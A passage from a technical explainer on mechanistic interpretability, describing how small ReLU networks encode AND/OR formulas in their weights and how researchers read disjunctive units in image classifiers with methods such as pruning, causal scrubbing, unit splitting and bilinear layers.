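Units with negative output weights counteract them. Unit 3, for instance, has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it fires for this hybrid and lowers the total. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it responds much less to the complete clause. The same effect appears in a simplified unit with weights of +1 from x₃ and x₄, −1 from their partners x₁₁ and x₀, and no bias.

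| Inputs that are on | Complete clause? | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 0 | no | −2 | 0 |

This unit does not activate for either clause, but it responds to only one of the four hybrids. Units with different arrangements of signs respond to the others, so the network needs several such units. Adler and colleagues describe these units as computing roughly an XOR, since they respond when one member of a pair is on and the other is off.

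The output unit computes the formula's OR, since any one complete code can push its total above zero. The ORs in the hidden units are a side effect of overlapping codes. We can't conclude from unit 4's activation alone that one of its four clauses is true, because a hybrid may have activated it.

### Measured biases

Since the bias separates AND from OR in a single unit, networks that learn ANDs should have more negative biases than networks that learn only an OR. Adler and colleagues tested this over ten training runs, comparing networks trained on the paired formulas, which require ANDs, with networks trained on a plain OR of all 16 inputs. They measured only units with positive output weights.

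| What the network learned | Average bias | Largest bias, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| ANDs of two inputs | −0.61 | 1.54 |
| OR of all inputs | 0.0079 | 0.0306 |

The difference is large and in the expected direction, but a bias of −0.61 doesn't by itself indicate an AND. A unit with this bias and two equal weights is an AND only if each weight is between about 0.31 and 0.61. With weights of 1, it is an OR. The bias has to be compared with the weights because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its output weight by the same constant, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A bias near zero is easier to interpret, because any positive input is then enough to activate the unit, whatever its weight.

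The sign of the bias becomes less informative as formulas grow. In a second set of experiments, with four variables per clause, nearly all units with positive output weights had negative biases when the formula had few clauses. Beyond about 15 to 20 clauses, more and more had positive biases. The researchers think a negative weight on one of a clause's inputs then takes the place of the negative bias.

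### Recovering the formula from the first layer

For formulas made of pairs, Adler and colleagues needed only the first-layer weights to recover the formula:

1. Remove the minus signs, so that every weight becomes positive.
2. For each input, compare its column of weights with every other column by calculating their correlation.
3. Pair the input with the one whose column correlates with its own most strongly.

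Paired inputs have similar weights in the units that support the formula and opposite weights in the units that count against it. The sizes match in both cases, so removing the signs allows both kinds of unit to contribute. In a small invented network whose clauses are "x₁ AND x₂" and "x₃ AND x₄", for example, the weights on x₁ and x₂ would match in size within each unit, as would those on x₃ and x₄.

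| Unit | Output weight | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | positive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | positive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| c | negative | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

With the signs included, the correlation between the columns of x₁ and x₂ is only 0.21, because the columns don't match at unit c. Without the signs, the correlation is exactly 1.

The researchers tested ten random formulas at each of several layer sizes and amounts of training data. With enough data, the procedure almost always recovered the whole formula. It failed when there was too little data, at about the point where the network itself made many errors on new inputs. In those cases the weights probably contained no formula to recover.

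The procedure also relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs. It finds a best match for every column, even in a network with no pairs. The matches need not be mutual, so x₃ could match x₁₁ while x₁₁ matches some other input. If the formula's form were unknown, such a mismatch would be a useful warning that it may not consist of pairs.

Signs alone can mislead when a unit's weights differ in size. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from networks designed for translation into logical rules. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and one AND unit has weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 and a bias of −12. Judged by its signs, the unit should fire only when input 4 is true and the other four are false. But when inputs 1 and 5 are false, they together contribute 12, which cancels the bias. Each of the other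 three inputs then adds 2 if its sign matches its weight's and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, so the unit fires when at least two of the three match.

The unit therefore fires for four of the 32 possible input combinations, not just the one expected from the signs. It is an OR of three rules, each ignoring a different one of the three weaker inputs. Baugh and colleagues correct the translation by splitting the unit into three, one for each rule.

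### An AND of ORs, learned as its opposite

Adler and colleagues expected that a network trained on the reverse kind of formula, an AND of ORs, would compute the ORs in its hidden layer and the AND at its output. They trained a 16-unit network on eight ORs joined by AND, beginning "(x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂)". Each input variable was on three quarters of the time, which made the formula true about as often as false.

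The few units with positive output weights showed little structure. Most units had negative output weights, and in these the two inputs of a pair had matching negative weights, usually with a positive bias. Such a unit computes roughly ReLU(1 − x₃ − x₁₁), which is above zero only when both inputs are off. Any pair with both inputs off therefore lowers the output. If every pair has at least one input on, small positive contributions from the other units make the answer "true".

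The network had learned an equivalent formula:

NOT ((NOT x₃ AND NOT x₁₁) OR (NOT x₉ AND NOT x₁₂) OR …)

All eight ORs are true exactly when no pair is completely off, so by De Morgan's law the two formulas always agree. The researchers observe that the network seems to favor an OR of ANDs but don't establish why.

One likely reason is that a ReLU unit's OR is graded. Suppose the hidden units computed x₃ + x₁₁ and the other seven sums, and the output unit added them up. An input with exactly one member of each pair on makes the formula true and gives a total of 8. An input with seven complete pairs and one missing pair makes the formula false but gives 14, so no threshold on the total gets both right. Detectors for missing pairs avoid this because a pair can be missing in only one way, with both members off.

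A search of this network for positive weights with a bias near zero, the pattern that indicated OR in the earlier measurements, would find eight kinds of absence detector and none of the eight ORs in the formula.

### How the codes form, and when they run out

Adler and colleagues tracked the weight patterns through training in a network with 32 hidden units and four clauses of four variables each. If signs are random, the four weights from a clause to a unit are all positive in 1 of 16 cases, and two are positive and two negative in 6 of 16. The network started close to these proportions.

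In the units with positive output weights, the all-positive pattern increased sharply during the first pass through the training data and stopped increasing after the second. The training error was still about 55 percent then. It fell to zero later, as the units with negative output weights changed from two positive and two negative weights per clause to one positive and three negative.

That last pattern detects near misses well, and near misses made up the false examples in this experiment. For example, a unit could have weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1. With all four inputs on, the pre-activation is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so the unit doesn't fire. If one of the three negatively weighted inputs is missing, the pre-activation rises to 1, and the unit counts against the formula. If the positively weighted input is missing, the unit doesn't fire, so other units must detect that case.

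Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found that the final codes grow from places where the starting weights already have nearly the right signs. Most of these places that fail to develop into codes are on units that already serve many clauses. When the researchers retrained one network after removing three quarters of its first-layer weights, training moved a clause off a unit that would otherwise have carried four. The retrained network had quite different codes from the original and reached an accuracy of 96.3 percent, compared with the original's 97.8 percent. The formula therefore doesn't determine which clauses share a unit.

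To find the limit of this scheme, Adler and colleagues kept 32 inputs and varied the number of four-variable clauses from 2 to 64. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, errors began when there were about as many clauses as units. A count of the available weights explains why. Let j be the number of hidden units, ℓ the number of inputs and k the number of clauses. About half of the units have positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those units are positive, which leaves jℓ/4 positive weights. A clause uses four of them in each unit of its code, so the average code has

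jℓ / 16k

units. For 32 inputs this is 2j/k, which equals two when there are as many clauses as units. The measured average at 32 units and 32 clauses was almost exactly two, and in all three network sizes errors began when it fell below a value between 1.5 and 2. The networks couldn't escape the limit by making more weights positive, because a unit with only positive weights responds equally to four inputs from one clause and four from different clauses. They also showed no sign of switching to some other method when the codes ran out.

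Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested whether crowding causes the errors. They trained eight units on eight clauses, then split each unit in two and divided its incoming weights between the halves, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy was 78.7 percent without a split. After further training, the split networks reached 88.7 percent if the weights were divided at random and 99.4 percent if each clause's inputs were kept together.

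Adler and colleagues moved closer to the case of a classifier, which has several outputs, by training 32 hidden units on two formulas at once, with eight clauses each. The network got both answers right for 97.3 percent of test inputs. Each hidden unit either carried codes for one of the two formulas or counted against both. A unit's weights looked random when arranged by the clauses of the wrong formula. With three formulas, the network got all the answers right for 95 percent of inputs. With four, which made 32 clauses for 32 units, the error rate was about a third.

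### Four lit pixels in a row

The task closest to vision in Adler and colleagues' work uses a one-dimensional image, a row of 128 pixels that are each on or off. The network has to decide whether the row contains four adjacent lit pixels. Apart from a few blank rows, every example has six lit pixels within a stretch of eight, so the false examples look much like the true ones. With 128 hidden units and 10,000 training images, the network reached 99 percent accuracy on new images.

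Units that support the answer "yes" usually have four positive weights along the row, then several negative ones, then four positive again. Suppose the weights are +1 and −1 in alternating runs of four, and the lit stretch of eight covers one run of each. If all four positive pixels are on, two of the negative ones must also be on, and the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. If only three positive pixels are on, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0. The unit therefore fires when the positive run is complete but not when one of its pixels is off. In units that count against "yes", the weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, so adjacent lit pixels cancel, but scattered ones may not.

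A run of four can start at 125 positions. On average, 12.8 units have four positive weights at a given position, and the codes of two positions share 2.4 units. Seventy units carry codes, so each serves about 23 positions on average, counting a run of five positive weights as two. All 70 have negative biases, although the biases started out random between −1 and 1.

Each of these units is thus an OR of about 23 patterns. It works because the researchers built the images so that the lit pixels always lie close together. Two pixels from one run and two from a distant run might also activate the unit, but no image contains that combination. The reported accuracy covers only images built this way, and scattered pixels could well produce false responses.

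The network outputs only yes or no, but its hidden layer also contains information about where the run is. The researchers wrote a program that reports a run at a position when every unit in that position's code is active enough. The program ignores units with negative output weights. They tested it on 50 trained networks, with 2,000 images each.

| Method | False alarms | Missed runs |
|---|---|---|
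| The network's own answer | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Reading the codes | 6.8% | 7.7% |

The program found the exact set of positions for 82.6 percent of images. About half of the images contain no run, so the correct answer for them is an empty list, and the figure for images with a run must be about 72 percent. That is still far above chance for a task the network was never trained to do.

### A network where every unit serves every AND

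In these networks a single unit's weights at least give a short list of clauses, but *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a network in which they don't. It has 100 on/off inputs and must output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. The standard version has 1,000 hidden units, and three inputs are on at a time.

A known design for this task resembles feature channel coding. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), each unit has a weight of 1 from a small random set of inputs, a weight of 0 from the rest, and a bias of −1. The unit therefore fires when at least two inputs in its set are on. Averaging the outputs of the units connected to both inputs in a pair estimates the AND of that pair.

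Training found something else. Nearly every weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of a unit's inputs and −0.25 for the other quarter, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which. For any pair of inputs, the units then fall into four groups. Newgas illustrates this with a bias of 0.05, leaving out the effect of other inputs:

| Weights from the two inputs | Both off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
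|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other inputs add noise, but each group contains many units, so much of the noise averages out. Every unit contributes to all 4,950 outputs, positively for some pairs and negatively for others. This remained true when the layer was wide enough to give each AND its own unit.

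With three inputs on and the same bias, such a unit fires if all three have positive weights, because the sum is then 0.35. If one of the three weights is negative, the sum is exactly 0 and the unit doesn't fire. Taken alone, the unit therefore looks as if it checks that none of its 25 or so negatively weighted inputs is on. That correctly describes when it fires, but leaves out all the ANDs that the unit helps to compute.

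The first layer may not need training. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, the AND of any two inputs can be read out by adding the units where their weights have the same sign and subtracting those where the signs differ. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the output weights formed a similar pattern, and the error was higher than with the two-valued weights only by a constant factor. Any matching columns in the frozen layer would be coincidences, because only the output weights were trained.

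The dense solution depends on few inputs being on at once. With ten or more on, the network increasingly used cruder methods, especially when it had no more hidden units than inputs. One was to output about 0.4 for each member of a pair that was on. Newgas also used weight decay, which favors spreading a computation over many small weights.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) re-examined a different toy model with the same name, a network with 50 units and 100 features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained this network without the unintended mixing in its target outputs, and on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The trained network was much closer to feature channel coding than to Newgas's dense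 circuit. Each of the 100 features had large positive weights to five to seven units and near-zero weights to the rest, and each unit served 10 to 12 features.

The researchers confirmed that these codes identify the features by moving one feature's activations to the units in another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. A unit in this network can reasonably be read as an OR of its 10 to 12 features, and the set of active units shows which feature is present.

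How much one unit's weights reveal therefore depends on the task and the training loss. In both the sparse and the dense networks, you have to compare units to find out what the layer computes, and in the dense one, a list of what each unit responds to isn't even a useful start.

### From on/off inputs to photographs

In all these networks, each input already stands for something that matters to the task. A single pixel in a photograph means hardly anything alone, and features comparable to x₃ or x₁₁ are spread over many pixels or over many units of an earlier layer. Adler and colleagues imitated this by mixing the 16 inputs with a fixed matrix before the first layer. The trained weights then looked random, and one could not tell from the largest of them which inputs a unit combined. Multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix recovered the codes, but this requires knowing the matrix, and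 for a photograph one would first have to discover the features. For later layers, the researchers outline a way to undo the mixing one layer at a time, but they don't yet have a method for carrying it out.

Kong and colleagues trained classifiers on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on photographs that CLIP's image encoder had converted into lists of numbers. The clauses for these tasks are unknown, so they grouped inputs with similar first-layer weights and kept each group together when they split the units. Accuracy improved, but no more than with random splits. With known formulas, keeping clauses together had worked clearly better than splitting at random, so the groups they found in the image classifiers were probably not the true features.

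Photographs also lack a sharp line between a complete pattern and a near miss. In the tasks with known formulas, a clause with three of its four inputs on is false, so the tasks reward units for rejecting incomplete patterns. An image classifier usually has to accept them, because a digit 3 with a short gap in its stroke is still a 3.

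## Reading disjunctions off the weights of image classifiers

There is no known formula to check a reading of an image classifier's weights against. The weights are easiest to read in the first layer, where each one belongs to a single pixel. A reader can consider a first-layer unit's weight image, bias and output weights together. The output weights are often the better clue to the unit's role, because weight images are usually blotchy. In deeper layers, the incoming weights come from other units, so a reader first has to find out what those units detect.

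### Ruling out digits in a pruned network

In a network with two hidden layers, a first-layer unit affects the class scores through every second-layer unit, which creates too many routes to follow by eye. Pruning removes most of these routes by setting weights to zero and retraining the rest. Researchers pruned a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each from 26,432 weights to 539. It still classified 90.5 percent of test digits correctly, but a diagram of its calculations had 963 nodes and was hard to follow.

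Pruning only the later layers worked better. Each first-layer unit fits into a single weight image no matter how many weights it has, so pruning it gains nothing. The resulting network kept 95 percent of its weights and reached 93.5 percent accuracy, and each class score depended on few enough weight images to fit into one diagram.

A reader who studied these diagrams noticed that the network recognizes a digit mostly by ruling out the others. Two units are "not-a-0" detectors, which fire for ink in the center, near the corners or at the edges, where a 0 has none, so each is an OR over places rather than digits. Two others are "not-a-9" detectors, though they also affect the scores for 0 and 4, and another three are "not-a-4" detectors.

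A "not-a-0" unit that lowers the score for 0 has a different effect from a 0 detector that raises it. Let z be the evidence against a 0. The "not-a-0" unit contributes −ReLU(z) to the score, and a 0 detector with opposite weights and bias contributes ReLU(−z). At z = 2 these are −2 and 0, and at z = −2 they are 0 and 2. The "not-a-0" unit can only lower the score, so it contributes nothing whether a 0 is perfect or barely acceptable.

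No hidden unit in this network affects the score for 2, so none of the weight images shows a 2 detector. The score is −2.39 for every image, and the network answers "2" only when all nine other scores fall below that.

Pruning seems to help less in larger image models. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. Zhang then looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces a model's decisions about one class. These sets averaged 15.0 percent of all nodes in the unpruned model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned versions. Classes also shared nodes at least as much after pruning as before. The remaining weights did fall into more distinct groups, so clearer grouping of weights doesn't guarantee simpler decisions.

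Language models trained with mostly zero weights from the start look more promising. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar error. Part of the contrast may arise because that figure is for connections and Zhang's is for nodes. The number of connections in Zhang's circuits also fell, by factors of about 3 and 9, but only because pruning had removed connections everywhere.

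### A network that answers yes to a 1 or to its inverse

The best-tested disjunction in a digit classifier comes from a small convolutional network that Stephen Casper of MIT published as a puzzle in February 2023. The network sorts MNIST images into two groups, here called yes and no, and Casper challenged others to work out the rule behind the labels. He later revealed the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. It adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between each image and one particular image of a 1. The label is yes if the total is small or large, and no if it is in between.

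Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle, and Heimersheim described the solution as StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. In their account, the network answers yes to images that resemble either the 1 or its inverse, a picture with ink everywhere except on the stroke. Let t be the target image and x the image to classify, with pixels from 0 to 1. They calculated

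s = x·(t − ½)

which adds half of the ink that falls on the stroke and subtracts half of the ink that falls elsewhere. Their rule gives yes if s is above about −30 or below about −68. It matches 96.2 percent of the network's answers. The network itself matches Casper's labels on 95.6 percent of test images, so some of the remaining mismatches are probably its own mistakes.

The two rules nearly coincide, disagreeing only when the target has grey pixels. Where the target pixel t is 0, its difference from x is x, and where t is 1, the difference is 1 − x. Both differences equal t − 2x(t − ½). Summing over all pixels gives a total difference of Σt − 2s, so the smaller the total difference, the higher s.

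A single ReLU unit that reads pixels couldn't compute this rule. Take one image with s = −20 and another with s = −80. Both should get a yes, but their even blend has s = −50 and should get a no. As any unit that fires for two images also fires for their blends, the task needs at least two units, one for each end of the scale:

| s | ReLU(s + 30) | ReLU(−s − 68) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10 | 0 | yes |
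| −50 | 0 | 0 | no |
| −80 | 0 | 12 | yes |

The output layer computes the OR, and neither hidden unit is disjunctive on its own. Both units' output weights push the answer toward yes, and the output bias pushes it toward no when neither unit fires.

The argument about blends is less strict for Casper's network, because its 200 hidden units take as input 400 numbers that two convolutional layers compute from the image, rather than pixels. A unit that fires for two lists of these numbers must fire for every mixture of the lists, but a mixture of two images may not produce a mixture of their lists. The convolutional layers could therefore have already given the two patterns similar numbers.

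When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the activations of the 200 hidden units along the two directions in which they varied most, the images formed a V, with the "no" images at the corner and the "yes" images along the two arms. Each arm depended on a few units, and images optimized to activate those units looked like a 1 or its inverse. By their count, 48 units detect the 1, 31 detect the inverse, and the other 121 are dead. All the units that matter push the answer toward "yes", so the OR lies in the output weights here too.

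### Testing the account by replacing activations

To test whether the two groups of units work as they seem to, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set each group to zero, which should have removed the pattern that the group detects. Zeroing the inverse-1 detectors instead made the classifier answer yes to almost every image.

They traced the problem to the group's baseline. On images without the inverse pattern, the inverse-1 detectors together lowered the yes score relative to the no score. Suppose a group contributes −3 to the yes score minus the no score when its pattern is absent and +2 when it is present. Setting the group to zero then raises this difference by 3 on every image without the pattern, much as if the group had detected the pattern there.

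Replacing each unit's activation with the lowest value it takes on any image in the dataset avoids this, because that value represents "nothing detected". The results then matched the account. On images similar to the inverse 1, removing the inverse-1 detectors reduced performance to the 50 percent expected by chance, while removing the 1 detectors had barely any effect. On images similar to the 1, the effects were reversed. Removing both groups always reduced performance to chance.

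The most demanding test, called causal scrubbing, replaced all the activations at once with activations from other images. The account determined which replacements should make no difference:

- A dead unit could take its activation from any image.
- A detector that should be silent could take its activation from any other image on which it should be silent.
- A detector that should fire could take its activation only from an image with a similar value of s.

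Between 93 and 94 percent of the network's answers stayed the same when the values of s differed by no more than about 1 percent. Roughly 6 percent of the network's behavior therefore depends on something the account leaves out.

Casper counted the result as a clear win for this kind of analysis, but regretted having published the target image as a hint. The hint let one person find the rule by experimenting with the network, without examining its internals. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used the hint, after noticing that the target image lay at the far end of one arm of the V. They used the weights only to find which direction in the activations favors yes, but found the patterns themselves from activations and optimized images.

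### Multiplying weights through several layers

A unit in a deeper layer has no weight image, but multiplying the weights of successive layers can produce a substitute. If a second-layer unit has weight aⱼ from first-layer unit j, and unit j has weight wⱼᵢ from pixel i, then the second-layer unit's expanded weight for pixel i is the sum of aⱼwⱼᵢ over all first-layer units. This calculation treats every ReLU as if it passed on its input unchanged.

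*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) applies expanded weights to InceptionV1. Unit 208 in layer 3b gets its strongest input from units that distinguish black-and-white regions from colored ones. Expanding the weights one layer further back showed that these inputs together make unit 208 respond to the absence of color in the center. The method is also useful for skipping InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, which squeeze many features into a few units that are often polysemantic as a result.

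For disjunctive units, ignoring the ReLUs can erase the patterns altogether. Take the earlier edge unit that adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its expanded weights are

(1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0)

as if neither pixel affected it. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in unit 345 of layer 3b. It fires at boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Units two layers back that respond to fine texture can excite or inhibit it, depending on the context, but the expanded weights suggest that they do neither.

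Even if the patterns don't cancel, expanded weights may not show how a unit combines them. In the six-pixel example, a second-layer unit can add a detector for all of pattern A to a detector for all of pattern B. Its expanded weights are A + B = (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0). A first-layer unit with the same weights would respond to the hybrid of pixels 1, 3 and 4 as strongly as to A or B, but the second-layer unit doesn't respond to the hybrid at all, because neither detector fires.

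A gradient calculated on a single image avoids both problems, since it includes only the units that fire on that image. For the edge unit, the gradient is (1, −1) on one kind of edge and (−1, 1) on the other. For the six-pixel unit, it is A on an image of A, B on an image of B, and zero on the hybrid. Voss and colleagues suggest collecting such gradients over many images and dividing them into the major cases, but this requires images as well as the weights.

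### Summarizing weights with a few factors

A deep convolutional unit can have weights from hundreds of units at each of many positions. Voss and colleagues condensed these weights with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. In six units that respond to fine texture next to coarse texture, two factors, one for each kind of texture, captured most of the structure, and their placement differed from unit to unit.

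Factors can also hide a disjunction, because the method merges inputs whose weights have the same layout. If a unit receives identical grids of weights from detectors p and q, a single factor made of equal parts of p and q reproduces both grids perfectly, so a reader sees one input instead of two. This happens with the texture-boundary units, where, according to Voss and colleagues, the basic version of the method puts the detectors for both directions into one component. The joined dog-head unit in InceptionV1 should be easier to read, since its grids for left-facing and right-facing heads are mirror images and can't both be multiples of one pattern.

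### Splitting a unit by what drives it

Dividing a unit's responses by their causes is similar to the suggestion of sorting gradients into cases. *PURE* does this by clustering a unit's top images by how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the response. Dreyer and colleagues compared this method with clustering the images by the activations in the unit's own layer. They tested both in several ResNets, using CLIP to measure how similar the images within each cluster looked. Clusters based on contributions were more distinct, and in ResNet-101 they were almost as distinct as clusters made by a separate vision model that compared the cropped image regions directly.

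Contributions measure only what drove a unit, so they leave out unrelated differences between the pictures that activate it. For example, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon. The pictures that activate it may also contain boats or airplanes, which change other activations in the layer without affecting this unit.

*PURE* leaves the network unchanged, but Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) edited the weights in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They looked for units in a late layer of ResNet-50 that matter for two classes but receive their input from different lower units for each. Unit 1660, for example, responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. The cosine similarity of its average inputs for the two classes is 0.47, just under the limit of 0.5.

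Their method replaces the unit with three new ones. One copy drops the weights that mainly serve the second class, and another copy drops those that mainly serve the first. Both copies still contain the weights that the two classes share, so a third unit holds only these, and the network subtracts it. Applied to the six-pixel unit, the method gives the following weighted sums:

| New unit | Weights | Sum for A | Sum for B |
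|---|---|---|---|
| For A | (0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| For B | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Shared part, subtracted | (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | (0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0) | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The total always equals the original weighted sum. It is still 1.8 for the hybrid of pixels 1, 3 and 4, so the split makes the unit easier to read but no more accurate.

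Across all the units that met the criterion, the copy for the first class averaged 114 percent of the original activation on images of that class and −21 percent on images of the second. The copy for the second class averaged −9 percent on images of the first class and 125 percent on images of the second. The shared part was close to zero, which suggests that little common input drives these units. This is partly because the researchers' limit of 0.5 excluded pairs of patterns with much shared input. The method also needs class labels and handles only two patterns at a time.

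*DUNE* works without labels and isn't limited to two patterns. Bağcı and colleagues used it to split the last-layer units of DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, into about eight times as many subunits. A score for the similarity of a unit's top images rose from 36 to 65. A score for how well one concept predicts a unit's activation, tested across activations of all strengths, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent because the subunits add up to the original units, while other methods lost up to seven points.

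The subunits also allow more precise interventions. In a model that writes captions for pictures, the researchers suppressed the subunits that contributed most to recognizing an object, such as a cake. The captions no longer mentioned the object, and they kept more of their other content than when the researchers suppressed the original units. This result is better evidence than the similarity of the subunits' top images that the subunits carry separate patterns. A drawback of *DUNE* is that it splits each unit independently, so the same pattern can appear in the subunits of many units.

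### Layers that multiply

Expanded weights fail because a ReLU's effect depends on whether its unit fires. Bilinear layers avoid this problem by having no ReLU. Each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

h = (w·x)(u·x)

Every class score is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect the weights of these products in one table per class, which they calculate from the network's weights without using any images. A standard operation called eigendecomposition rewrites the score as

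λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the patterns v₁, v₂ and so on are at right angles to each other. The size of each number λ shows how much its pattern matters, and its sign shows whether the pattern counts for or against the class.

A number and its negative have the same square, so even one squared term is an OR. The term is large if ink falls mainly on either the positive or the negative part of the pattern, and small if the two balance. With v = (1, −1), the term (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 for a light-dark or dark-light edge and 0 for plain grey. One bilinear unit can compute this, whereas ReLU units need two layers.

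Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST. For most digits, the strongest pattern looked like the digit or emphasized one of its curves. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detected the top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. An upward curve at the upper right was among the patterns that counted against a 5. A few patterns per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. The strongest patterns were similar across networks trained from different random starting weights, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9.

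They also trained a bilinear network on Casper's task. One pattern had a large positive λ and was enough to solve it, with the 1 as its positive part and the surrounding area as its negative part. The rule of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn shows why this works. A value of s above −30 or below −68 is more than about 19 away from −49, so the answer is yes when

(s + 49)² > 19²

The number 49 has to come from a bias. Without the bias, the square would be large for inverse 1s but small for many images similar to the 1, since s is negative for most digits. Pearce and colleagues found that this task, unlike their others, benefited greatly from biases. Their result doesn't solve the original puzzle from weights alone, because they had to train a new network of a different kind.

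This decomposition doesn't always return the patterns that a network combines. Suppose a class score is (A·x)² + (B·x)², where A and B are the six-pixel patterns. A and B share a pixel, so they aren't at right angles, and the decomposition can't return them. It returns A + B = (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0) and A − B = (1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0), and gives the first more weight. A reader who sees this sum and difference might not guess that the score is an OR of A and B. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that requiring right angles may make patterns harder to interpret, and suggest looking for decompositions without this restriction.

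### Deeper bilinear networks and ordinary ReLU networks

Stacking bilinear layers multiplies more inputs together, up to eight at a time with three layers. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) points out that the complete table of products soon becomes too large to write down but can be split into smaller tables, one per layer. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) used this structure in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* to analyze a three-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers.

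In the first two layers, about 90 percent of the weight was on products of a feature and a constant, which add up to ordinary weighted sums. The researchers could therefore trace patterns from the last layer back to the pixels by multiplying weights, much as with expanded weights but with far less distortion. The strongest pattern for each digit looked like that digit. The researchers would have missed this simple structure if they had analyzed each layer separately. The network reached 85.4 percent accuracy, compared with 87.3 percent for a similar ReLU network.

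Bilinear layers have a similar disadvantage elsewhere. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that in some settings they perform worse than the layers in current language models and need more data. It proposes an activation function that closes the gap while keeping the weights readable.

Belrose and Rigg's *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) approximates the ReLU layers of existing networks with sums and products of inputs, then decomposes the result in the same way. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the approximation explained over 95 percent of the variation in the outputs. Belrose and Rigg also made a simpler approximation without products. When they removed the ten input directions it relied on, out of 784, people could still read the digits, but the original network did no better than guessing.

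The approximation describes class scores better than it describes selective hidden units. If a unit's pre-activation z follows a standard normal distribution, the unit fires for half of all inputs, and the best quadratic approximation of ReLU(z), about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², captures 97 percent of the variation in its activation. If the average pre-activation is instead two standard deviations below zero, the unit fires for only about 2 percent of inputs, and the best quadratic captures just 35 percent. Disjunctive units, which are of most interest here, are inactive on many images, so the method may describe them worst.

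### Which images occur and which units ever fire

Belrose and Rigg's approximation also requires an assumption about the inputs, which they model as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, one for each digit. We need some information about the inputs even to tell whether a unit is dead. A first-layer unit's highest possible pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, reached when the pixels with positive weights are fully on and the rest are off. If this is zero or less, the unit can never fire. The positive weights of the six-pixel unit add up to 2.7, so a bias of −3 makes it dead on any image. With a bias of −2.5, it fires when A and B appear together, but if they never do in the dataset, it is still dead in practice. We can't tell from the weights alone whether they do, and many of the 121 dead units in Casper's network could be dead only because the dataset lacks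 the images that would activate them.

In the same network, a pattern can differ from the images that trigger it. No handwritten digit looks like an inverse 1, which would be almost entirely black. The image at the far end of that arm of the V was a 0, which has plenty of ink but little where the 1 has its stroke. So on real digits, the inverse-1 detectors respond to a lot of ink away from the 1's stroke, although the optimized images and the labeling rule both suggest a more unusual pattern.

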